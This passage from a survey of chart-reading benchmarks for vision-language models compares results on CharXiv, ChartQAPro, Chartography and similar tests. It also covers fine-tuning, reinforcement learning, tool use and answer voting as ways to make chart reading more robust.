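Before introducing CharXiv, Wang and colleagues tested whether models would still score highly on older benchmarks after small modifications. They took 174 questions from ChartQA, FigureQA and DVQA. In FigureQA and DVQA, software drew the charts and filled in the questions from fixed templates. The researchers then made two modified sets, one with the same charts but newly written questions that departed from the templates, and one with the same types of question but different charts, taken from scientific papers.

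SPHINX V2, an open model, fell from 63.2% (110 correct answers) on the original set to 28.7% (50 correct answers) on the set with new questions. This is the paper's widely quoted drop of 34.5 points. The charts were the same in both sets, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform on a redrawn chart.

Wang and colleagues chose the replacement charts for "similar visual complexity", but their data, labels and designs differed from those of the originals. A fall in scores on this set could come from any of those differences.

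Most of the open models did much worse on both modified sets, while proprietary models stayed close to their original scores. The proprietary models serve as a rough control, because their scores should also have fallen if the new questions and charts had been much harder.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the open models' training data was too similar to the test. They had chosen these models because their developers were known to have trained them on the training portions of DVQA and ChartQA. A model trained on thousands of questions from one template can learn a shortcut that works only for that template. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by training a model without those datasets. The open models were also weaker in general. The best of them scored 29.2% on CharXiv's reasoning questions, compared with 47.1% for GPT-4o, so greater ability could also explain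 why the proprietary models' scores held steady.

### From ChartQA to ChartQAPro

By 2025, the best models' scores on ChartQA were too close to distinguish them. *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) lists scores of 90.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 89.5% for the open model Qwen2.5-VL and 87.2% for Gemini. The paper introduces a harder benchmark, with 1,948 questions on 1,341 charts from 99 sources. The charts include dashboards and infographics, and some questions build on earlier ones or can't be answered from the chart.

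Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.8% on ChartQAPro when prompted to reason step by step, almost 35 points less than on ChartQA. It scored 43.6% when prompted to answer directly. People scored 85% on ChartQAPro.

Stricter grading is unlikely to explain the fall, because ChartQAPro keeps the 5% tolerance for numbers and gives partial credit for text answers that nearly match. Unfamiliar chart types probably don't explain much of it either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58% on bar charts, 51% on line charts and 64% on pie charts, the three types in ChartQA, and did about as well on dashboards (57%) and infographics (59%).

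The remaining possible explanations for the fall are harder questions, charts that are harder to read, and brittleness. Masry and colleagues note that most ChartQA charts have numbers printed on the bars or slices, but many ChartQAPro charts don't. In ChartR, deleting printed values halved one model's score, so this difference alone could account for a large part of the fall. The ChartQAPro team examined 150 errors and found that the main problem for proprietary models was misreading values.

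They also report that open models had only seemed to match proprietary ones. The best open model on ChartQAPro, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 37.2%. It is older than Qwen2.5-VL, which had scored 89.5% on ChartQA, so the two scores don't show how far any single model fell.

### One chart or several

*Beyond Single Plots* (Efat, Song and Tavanapong, 2026) came closer to a controlled comparison. The study used 365 questions from an existing benchmark, MultiChartQA, each answerable from a single chart. The model received either that chart alone or an image combining it with the other charts from the same set. The questions and correct answers were identical in both conditions.

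The three proprietary models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, lost between 27 and 37 points when the charts were combined. The open general-purpose models lost between 4 and 36 points. Two small models specialised for charts lost only 5 to 6 points, but they had done poorly on the single charts, so they had little accuracy to lose.

Efat and colleagues attribute the losses to the added work of finding the right chart and reasoning about it among the others. Ambiguous questions could also be a cause. The researchers replaced phrases such as "the first chart" in the original questions with "the chart", so if two charts in the combined image both have a highest bar, "the highest bar in the chart" could refer to either one. Another possible cause is that each chart became smaller. If someone stacks the ferry chart with two others and the model shrinks the result to the original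 height, a thousand passengers take up about 2 pixels instead of 7.

The researchers also built a benchmark, PolyChartQA, from 534 figures in computer science papers. Each figure contains at least two charts, and the questions don't specify which one to use. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, correctly answered about 70% of the 519 human-written questions. In a sample of the questions that every model got wrong, the models chose the wrong chart in 15–21% of cases and the wrong line within a chart in 21–26%.

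PolyChartQA also shows how much a score can depend on who wrote the questions. GPT-4.1 wrote another 2,175 of them, and all three proprietary models did better on these:

| Model | Questions written by people | Questions written by GPT-4.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.7% | 74.9% | 9.2 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.0% | 80.3% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.0% | 86.0% | 27.0 points |

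GPT-4.1's large advantage on its own questions is partly a selection effect. It also wrote the answers, and a researcher checked the question-answer pairs and discarded about half, so the remaining pairs were mostly ones GPT-4.1 had already got right. The differences for the other two models are a better guide to how much easier the generated questions were.

### Charts that professionals use

By mid-2026, the best models scored above 80% on ChartMuseum and around 90% on CharXiv. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) then presented a benchmark on which none of them reached 50%. The researchers work at Surge AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. Professionals such as clinicians, engineers and traders wrote the benchmark's 100 tasks. The charts include survival curves, contour maps, candlestick charts of share prices and three-dimensional surfaces.

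The July 2026 tests covered 18 models, some at more than one level of reasoning effort, with each task run 20 times. The models had no tools, so they couldn't run code, crop the image or zoom in. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 45.0% at its highest reasoning effort and 39.5% at its default setting. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 35.9%, Claude Fable 5 scored 34.8% and Mistral Large 3 came last with 9.0%.

Garre and colleagues conclude that high scores on the older benchmarks don't show that a model is ready for professional use. That is a fair conclusion, but part of the gap of about 40 points comes from how the researchers chose the tasks, so the gap doesn't measure brittleness. They kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it. Suppose they had started with 300 candidates, all the models had solved 200 of them, and the best model had also solved 45 of the other 100. That model would score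 82% on the full pool but 45% on the published benchmark. These numbers are invented, since the paper doesn't report how many candidates the researchers dropped.

The grading also differs. One task asks for the 50th-percentile height of a four-year-old girl on a growth chart. The reference answer is 101.0 cm, and graders accept 100 to 101. One model followed the correct curve but answered 101.5, which counted as wrong. Under ChartQA's 5% rule, anything from about 96 to 106 cm would have passed. The experts set each range according to how precisely a person can read that chart, so the ranges aren't always narrower than 5%. On a map of wind speeds where the answer is 150 miles per hour, they might accept 140 to 150.

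An answer with several parts gets credit only if every part is right. One question asks for the three directions from which strong winds blew longest. The answer is south, south-southwest and west. A model that named south, south-southwest and southwest scored zero.

Some tasks also depend on professional conventions that the chart doesn't state. One engineering chart gives the length of a riprap apron, a bed of stones that stops water from a pipe washing away the soil. The question gives a flow too small to appear on the curve for that pipe. Engineers would then use the lowest value on the curve, 26 feet, and add the pipe's diameter of 4 feet to get a width of 30 feet. Many models instead extended the curve beyond its plotted range. One estimated a length of about 32 feet, applied a formula it had made up and answered 44. A careful reader with no engineering training could easily extend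 the curve too, so the task tests knowledge as well as chart reading.

Many failures did involve reading. In one diagram of flows between sectors, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones beside it. Models often picked the right curve but misjudged its height. On three-dimensional surfaces, no model used the gridlines that help people find a point's coordinates. Garre and colleagues report that a single misread value often spoiled an otherwise correct calculation, as the multiplying-errors explanation predicts.

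Eleven of the twelve models tested at two levels of reasoning effort scored higher at the higher level, and the median gain across all twelve was 4.5 points. GPT-5.4 gained 15.5 points, while Grok 4.5, the one exception, lost 0.6. In the responses the researchers read, models often reasoned at greater length from a misreading instead of looking at the chart again.

These scores don't show how a model would respond if someone changed a chart it had read correctly. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed more than half of its attempts on Chartography but did well on the edited legends in LegendBench.

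### The newest models

Chartography's scores rose quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for the model of that name, gives these results, again without tools and mostly at each model's highest reasoning effort:

| Model | Chartography score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 72.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.8% |

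The table includes GPT-6 Astra but not its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The benchmark has 100 tasks, and the gaps between the top three models are only one or two tasks each, so their order means little. The scores also may not come from identical test runs. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that it usually takes figures for rival models from their developers or from public leaderboards, and sometimes runs the tests itself.

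Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026. Its successor followed on 9 November with improved vision, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score rose by almost 29 points in those ten weeks. Garre and colleagues' choice of tasks can't explain this rise, because they finished testing before either model was released.

Contamination is harder to rule out because Garre and colleagues published all the tasks with their answers, so later models could have been trained on them. Models from three developers reached similar scores. This could reflect better chart reading across the industry or training on the same public files, which all three developers could access. Changing the data in the charts, as Jiang and colleagues did with ChartMuseum, would help distinguish the two explanations.

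Scores on the older benchmarks had also risen by July 2026. This comparison uses the best scores without tools that Garre and colleagues list for that month, except for Chartography, where it uses Anthropic's figure from November:

| Benchmark | Best score in the original paper | Best score in 2026, no tools | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv | 47.1% on reasoning, 84.5% on description (2024) | 93% | 80.5% on reasoning, 92.1% on description |
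| ChartMuseum | 63.0% (2025) | 86% | 93% |
| ChartQAPro | 55.8% (2025) | 72% | 85% |
| Chartography | 45.0% (2026) | 73.4% | Not reported |

Garre and colleagues don't specify which CharXiv questions the 93% covers. Most of CharXiv's questions are descriptive, so a combined score mostly reflects those. Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes models' results question by question, lists GPT-4o at 77% on descriptive and reasoning questions combined, far above its 47.1% on reasoning alone. But 93% is higher than the human score on either type, so the best models had passed the human baseline whichever questions the 93% covers.

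When models score near the top of a benchmark, errors in the reference answers start to matter. Garre and colleagues write that many of the remaining errors on older benchmarks come from faulty reference answers. The Stanford data contain a likely example, a CharXiv question asking for the labels in a legend. The reference answer has a stray quotation mark in the middle. One model gave the same labels in the same order without the quotation mark, and the grader counted its answer as wrong. None of the 37 models got credit for that question.

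ChartQAPro may have a similar problem. When its authors checked one another's questions, their answers initially agreed only 66% of the time. They settled the disagreements and corrected the errors they found, but some ambiguous questions may remain. People answer 15% of the questions incorrectly.

### What tools add

A model that can run Python code can crop and enlarge part of a chart, or measure a bar in pixels. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives scores with and without Python for three Anthropic models from 2026. FigQA is a test on figures from biology papers:

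| Model | ChartMuseum, no tools | ChartMuseum, Python | ChartQAPro, no tools | ChartQAPro, Python | FigQA, no tools | FigQA, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 69.4% | 72.3% | 80.4% | 87.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 80.7% | 92.2% | 71.2% | 73.6% | 82.4% | 89.3% |
| Mythos 5 | 85.9% | 93.2% | 71.6% | 72.9% | 88.9% | 90.7% |

The post reverses the labels for ChartQAPro, listing the lower score in each pair as the one with tools. This is probably a mistake, because Mythos 5's lower scores, 86% on ChartMuseum and 72% on ChartQAPro, match the best scores without tools in *Chartography*.

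On ChartMuseum, access to Python reduced Mythos Preview's errors by more than half and Mythos 5's by about half, and both models then scored about as high as the benchmark's human readers. If the models used the code mainly to enlarge or measure parts of the chart, many of their errors without it came from seeing too little detail rather than from misunderstanding the question. Enlarging the image can't help a model that answers from memory without looking at the chart.

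Python added less than 3 points to each model's score on ChartQAPro, and all three ended up between 72% and 74%. Scores could level off like this because of faulty reference answers, or because the hard part of some questions is deciding what to calculate or recognising that the chart doesn't contain the answer.

A score without tools is better evidence of how precisely a model sees a chart, while a score with tools is a better guide to what users can expect from a product that runs code. If one model is tested with tools and another without them, their ChartMuseum scores could differ by more than 10 points even if the two models read charts equally well.

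## Attempts to make chart reading more robust

The gains from Python on ChartMuseum suggest that many errors there came from seeing too little detail. Other remedies can test other explanations. For example, if training on unusual designs stops a model from failing on them, unfamiliarity was probably part of the problem. But this reasoning is reliable only when a remedy changes one thing, and training can change how a model reads, reasons and formats its answers at once. Most experiments of this kind use small open models, which outside researchers can afford to retrain.

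### Two ways to train a model

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on questions with reference answers. Each update makes the model more likely to produce each token of the reference answer. If that answer is just "74", the training doesn't show the model how to reach it, so some researchers fine-tune on worked solutions instead, usually generated by a larger model.

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes its own solutions and a program scores the final answer. In a common version, the model answers each question several times. If *rᵢ* is the score of answer *i*, the training signal for that answer is

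*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*)) / standard deviation(*r*).

Training makes answers with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. Suppose a model answers the ferry question eight times, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and is right twice. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a signal of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, there is no signal and the model learns nothing from that chart.

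The score depends on the final answer, so a shortcut that arrives at 74 earns as much as a careful reading of the legend.

### Reinforcement learning on 448 charts

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chart-RL*, applied this method to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model from 2025. They chose 448 CharXiv charts with questions that had checkable answers and took several steps, such as finding the accuracy of the model with the second-highest running time. The reward was one point for an answer close enough to the correct number and another for following the required format. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on the answers alone and on worked solutions from GPT-4o. They also tried reinforcement learning on 6,200 easy PlotQA charts, where the model only had to read off one number. These are the percentages of correct answers on two benchmarks that weren't used in training:

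| Training | MultiChartQA | ChartInsights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 36.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 32.9 | 34.7 |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 39.1 | 40.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 448 hard charts | 41.1 | 40.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 10 hard charts | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6,200 easy charts | 34.8 | 36.0 |

Reinforcement learning did much better than fine-tuning on answers, but fine-tuning on worked solutions achieved most of that improvement. Practice in multi-step reasoning therefore seems to matter more than the choice of training method.

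Training on ten hard charts produced more than half of the improvement. Ten charts can't cover many combinations of chart type, palette and layout, so the model must have learned to make better use of abilities it already had. Learning the answer format can't fully explain the improvement, because training on easy charts rewarded the same format and didn't help. Accuracy on the easy charts soon levelled off at around 90%. If a model has an independent 90% chance of being right each time, it will get all eight answers right on 43% of charts and learn nothing from them.

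The researchers then tested robustness on RobustCQA's redrawn charts. Reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on answers in 18 of 25 categories, tied in five and lost in two. Its largest leads were 6 points, on charts with hatching, moved legends, rotated axis labels and one kind of stepped line. It lost by 3 points on logarithmic scales and by 2 on charts with changed scaling.

This is weaker evidence of robustness than the count of 18 suggests. The researchers didn't report the untrained model's scores on RobustCQA, and fine-tuning on answers had made the model worse on the other two benchmarks. Beating the fine-tuned model therefore doesn't prove that reinforcement learning improved on the untrained model. The differences are also small. Even with 400 questions per category, a score near 35% has a margin of error of about 5 points.

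The table also includes a category called "benchmark", which appears to be the original charts. On these, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 52% and the fine-tuned model scored 47%. Averaged over the other 24 categories, their scores were about 36% and 34%. The model trained by reinforcement learning therefore read charts better overall, but it was no less sensitive to redrawing, losing about 16 points compared with 13 for the fine-tuned model.

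The training set didn't include redrawn copies of the same chart, so the model had no direct practice at ignoring changes in design. It may still have seen similar designs, since moved legends and hatching are common in scientific papers. But logarithmic scales are also common there, and the model did worse on them than the fine-tuned model did. The researchers didn't count how often each design appeared in training, so the results can't show whether the model had become better at reading charts in general or was familiar with these designs.

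### Practice at estimating values

Zhang and colleagues, who created the CRBench benchmark of charts without printed values, also trained a model called ChartReasoner to estimate values. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 68,500 worked solutions that went through the axes, scales and legend before giving an answer. They then used reinforcement learning on 3,400 questions that the model got right only some of the time.

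Its reward gave partial credit for near misses. If *d* is the relative error, an answer scored

(1 − *d* / 0.02)² when *d* < 0.02, and 0 otherwise.

For the ferry bar at 74, an answer of 74 earns 1, an answer of 75 earns about 0.1 and an answer of 76 earns nothing. These are the overall scores on CRBench:

| Version of the model | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 57.7% | 66.3% |
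| Untrained, reasoning step by step | 56.6% | 60.7% |
| ChartReasoner, reasoning step by step | 61.3% | 67.1% |

When both reasoned step by step, the larger model scored more than 6 points higher than its untrained version. But it scored less than 1 point higher than the untrained version answering directly, so training had mostly recovered the accuracy lost to step-by-step reasoning. On radar charts, an unusual layout, ChartReasoner-7B scored 32% even after much practice at estimating values. That was only 5 points above the untrained model answering directly, and most of the large gap with people remained.

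The same pipeline generated the training charts and the synthetic test charts, so CRBench mainly tests models on familiar designs. Zhang and colleagues also report strong results on public benchmarks and conclude that the skill generalises broadly, but they compared ChartReasoner-7B with older chart models, not with its own base model. ChartReasoner-7B scored 43.4% on CharXiv's reasoning questions and 63.9% on its descriptive ones. *Learning More from Less* lists the base model at 41.2% and 66.4%. The two evaluations may have used different prompts and graders, but these figures show little sign of a broad gain.

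### Describing the image first

Reinforcement learning can itself encourage shortcuts. Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, found that a model trained this way often wrote short, empty reasoning, which was enough for easy training questions but not for harder ones. They therefore made the model describe the image before reasoning about it. To reward useful descriptions, they gave each one to the language model without the image and checked whether it could answer the question. The total reward was

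*R* = answer + format + 0.1 × description,

where each part is 0 or 1. In one experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on ChartQA and tested it on two benchmarks of visual mathematics:

| Training | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 19.1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 59.0% | 18.2% |
| With a description first | 62.6% | 20.9% |
| With a reward for the description | 64.6% | 22.7% |

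Plain reinforcement learning on charts made the model slightly worse on other material, and having it describe the image first reversed the decline. This fits the shortcut explanation, but the result also depended on a setting that limits how far the model can drift from its starting point. With the usual fixed limit, the full method scored 60.9% on MathVista, below the untrained model. With a looser fixed limit, the model still met the required format, but it put its reasoning in the description section and left the reasoning section empty.

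The reward also depends on whether a description leads to the right answer, not on whether it is accurate. A model that has memorized the answer 74 could write "the tallest orange bar is 74" without measuring the bar. Xia and colleagues tried to prevent this by rejecting descriptions that contained reasoning or solutions, but an invented reading can look like plain description. They didn't test the model on versions of the charts with changed data, which would expose invented readings.

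### Practice on changed charts

A more direct approach is to train on pairs of charts that look alike but have different answers. *Learning More from Less* describes one such method, ChartCF, which uses GPT-5 to edit the code behind a chart so that the answer to the question changes. On the ferry charts, this training would penalise stale predictions by making 74 more likely than 62 when the model sees the original chart, and by making 74 more likely with the original chart than with the changed one.

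Training on 4,000 such pairs raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on CharXiv from 66.4% to 75.1% for descriptive questions and from 41.2% to 44.4% for reasoning questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 8,000 charts raised descriptive accuracy only to 71.5% and lowered reasoning accuracy to 39.4%. Comparing the charts within each pair therefore improved accuracy beyond what the extra charts alone achieved.

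The researchers kept the visual encoder fixed, so the improvement must have come from the language model making better use of what the encoder already recorded. This agrees with the measurements showing that models contain information they don't use. Training on the less similar half of 10,000 pairs raised descriptive accuracy to 75.7%, but training on the more similar half left it at 66.4%, perhaps because the encoder recorded the subtlest differences too faintly for the language model to learn from them. Adding irrelevant changes, such as new colours, also made the training less effective.

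The benchmarks in this study contain ordinary charts, so the results don't show whether the model made fewer stale predictions or whether training on one kind of edit helped with another.

In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) drew each dataset in eight styles and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give its own most common answer on all of them, without using the correct answers. They trained it on bar, line and scatter charts and tested it on kinds of chart left out of training, namely pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes.

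The model's answers became more consistent, but its accuracy on the unseen kinds of chart fell in all five runs, by 8 to 19 points when it answered from a single drawing. If the model reads the ferry bar as 68 in five of eight drawings, this method teaches it to answer 68 for the other three too.

The training target caused the problem, so the experiment doesn't rule out that training on redrawn charts with correct answers could help. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) describes a reward that avoids this problem for images and their rotated copies by giving a bonus for matching answers only when both are correct.

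### Converting the chart to a table

Other remedies change what a model does when it answers. The model can first convert the chart to a table or code, then calculate from the extracted numbers. This separates reading from arithmetic, but it doesn't correct values the model misread.

Suppose a model extracts the original ferry data and makes one mistake, recording 72 instead of 74 for the South route in summer. A program then calculates from the table:

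| Question | Correct answer | Answer from the table | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| South route's passengers over the year | 177 | 175 | 1% |
| South route's lead over the North route in summer | 6 | 4 | 33% |

Both calculations are exact. The sum dilutes the mistake and the subtraction magnifies it, but neither reveals it.

In about four-fifths of cases in Khanbayov and Kurban's tests, the model misread at least one value it needed, and it rarely gave a wrong answer after reading every value correctly. The researchers asked for these values in separate questions and didn't check how reliable that method was. But the result agrees with Chen and colleagues' estimate that correcting the extracted values would fix most later errors.

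Training can make models more accurate at converting charts to tables. He and colleagues first taught a model to locate single marks within a system of axes, and only then to produce whole tables. They report much better numerical accuracy, and also built an interface for people to check and correct the output. *Chart-RVR* (2025) introduced a method that rewards a model for rebuilding the chart's table before it reasons. According to *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), this method raised accuracy from 48.7% to 53.4% on EvoChart, a benchmark outside the training data, but lowered it from 80.5% to 78.7% on PlotQA. The gain on EvoChart comes from the training as well as the table.

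### Zooming in

Cropping lets a model look again at part of a chart in more detail. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CharTool*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to crop images, to run code for calculations, or to do both. They used reinforcement learning, with a small bonus for using a tool when the final answer was correct. The scores are for numerical questions on ChartBench and reasoning questions on the other two benchmarks:

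| Version of the model | ChartBench | ReachQA | CharXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no tools | 48.1% | 26.8% | 31.3% |
| Trained with cropping | 52.0% | 32.2% | 37.9% |
| Trained with code | 45.5% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| Trained with both | 51.7% | 36.7% | 41.4% |

On ChartBench, cropping helped and code on its own made results worse, as one might expect if the main difficulty was reading the values. On the other two benchmarks, code helped more than cropping, so calculation must have been a real obstacle there. Different benchmarks apparently reveal different weaknesses in the same model.

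All three trained versions were also trained on new charts, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. A version trained with reinforcement learning but without tools scored 36.0% on CharXiv, which suggests that the tools added about 5 points beyond training alone. It scored 61.6% on ReachQA's recognition questions, about the same as the version with both tools.

### Comparing answers across redrawings

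If a model's errors depend on the drawing, asking the same question about several drawings should help. Khanbayov and Kurban combined the answers to eight redrawings, taking the most common answer or, for numbers, the median. Suppose a model reads the ferry bar as 58, 68, 73, 74, 74, 74, 75 and 76. The median is 74, and the two bad readings do no damage. As a control, they combined eight answers to a single drawing:

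| Model | One answer | Eight answers, one drawing | Eight redrawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.1% | 56.3% | 62.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.3% | 57.6% | 62.4% |

Asking again about the same drawing hardly helped, so random token sampling wasn't the main problem. Redrawing the chart added 5.5 to 6.1 points, which shows that some errors depended on the chart's appearance. The plotting software had the largest effect, more than twice that of any other factor, and most other factors had no clear effect. But switching software changes many details of a chart at once, so this result doesn't identify which feature was responsible.

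The method is limited in practice because it requires the data behind the chart. Khanbayov and Kurban had that data for every chart, but someone with only an image would have to extract it before redrawing the chart. If the extraction turned 74 into 68, all eight redrawings would show 68, and the model could give the same wrong answer for each one.

One way to make chart reading more robust is to ask a model the same question several times, altering the image or the wording each time, and combine its answers. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an average gain of 4.1 points from this method on a range of visual tasks. However, these alterations can't separate two bars that are hard to tell apart in the original chart.

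Voting also discards some correct answers. In *Chart-CoCa* (2025), the accuracy of a majority vote over repeated answers to the same chart levelled off at 64.9% on descriptive questions, although at least one answer was right 85% of the time. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. When the model was given five of its own answers before producing a final one, it scored 69.6%, compared with 61.4% for a majority vote among five answers.

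### Which gains carry over

Training models in multi-step reasoning and having them use tools have both improved scores on benchmarks outside the training data. This is evidence that the gains carry over to new charts and questions, but not that they carry over to new ways of altering a chart. Chart-RL's results on RobustCQA come closest to testing this. Chart-RL improved chart reading but did not reduce the drop in scores on redrawn charts.

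Training on one kind of chart seems to help models mainly with that kind. *ChartArena* (2026) tests how well models convert charts into structured data. Adding real printed and hand-drawn charts to the training set raised scores by 6.6 points on printed charts and 5.0 on hand-drawn ones, but lowered them by 0.8 on ordinary digital charts. Removing artificially altered charts from the training set lowered scores by only 2.0 points. Similarly, in the CharTool experiments, training only on charts from scientific papers gave the best score on CharXiv's descriptive questions, which are also about charts from scientific papers, while training only on synthetic charts gave slightly better results on the reasoning questions.

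Training can also improve accuracy while reducing robustness. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised open models' benchmark scores but could make the models easier to mislead with false captions or faulty reasoning in the prompt. Adding misleading examples to the training made the models more robust, but their written reasoning could still become a less faithful account of how they reached their answers. Closed models had similar weaknesses but resisted the misleading text much better, so the problem may lie in how researchers currently train open models.
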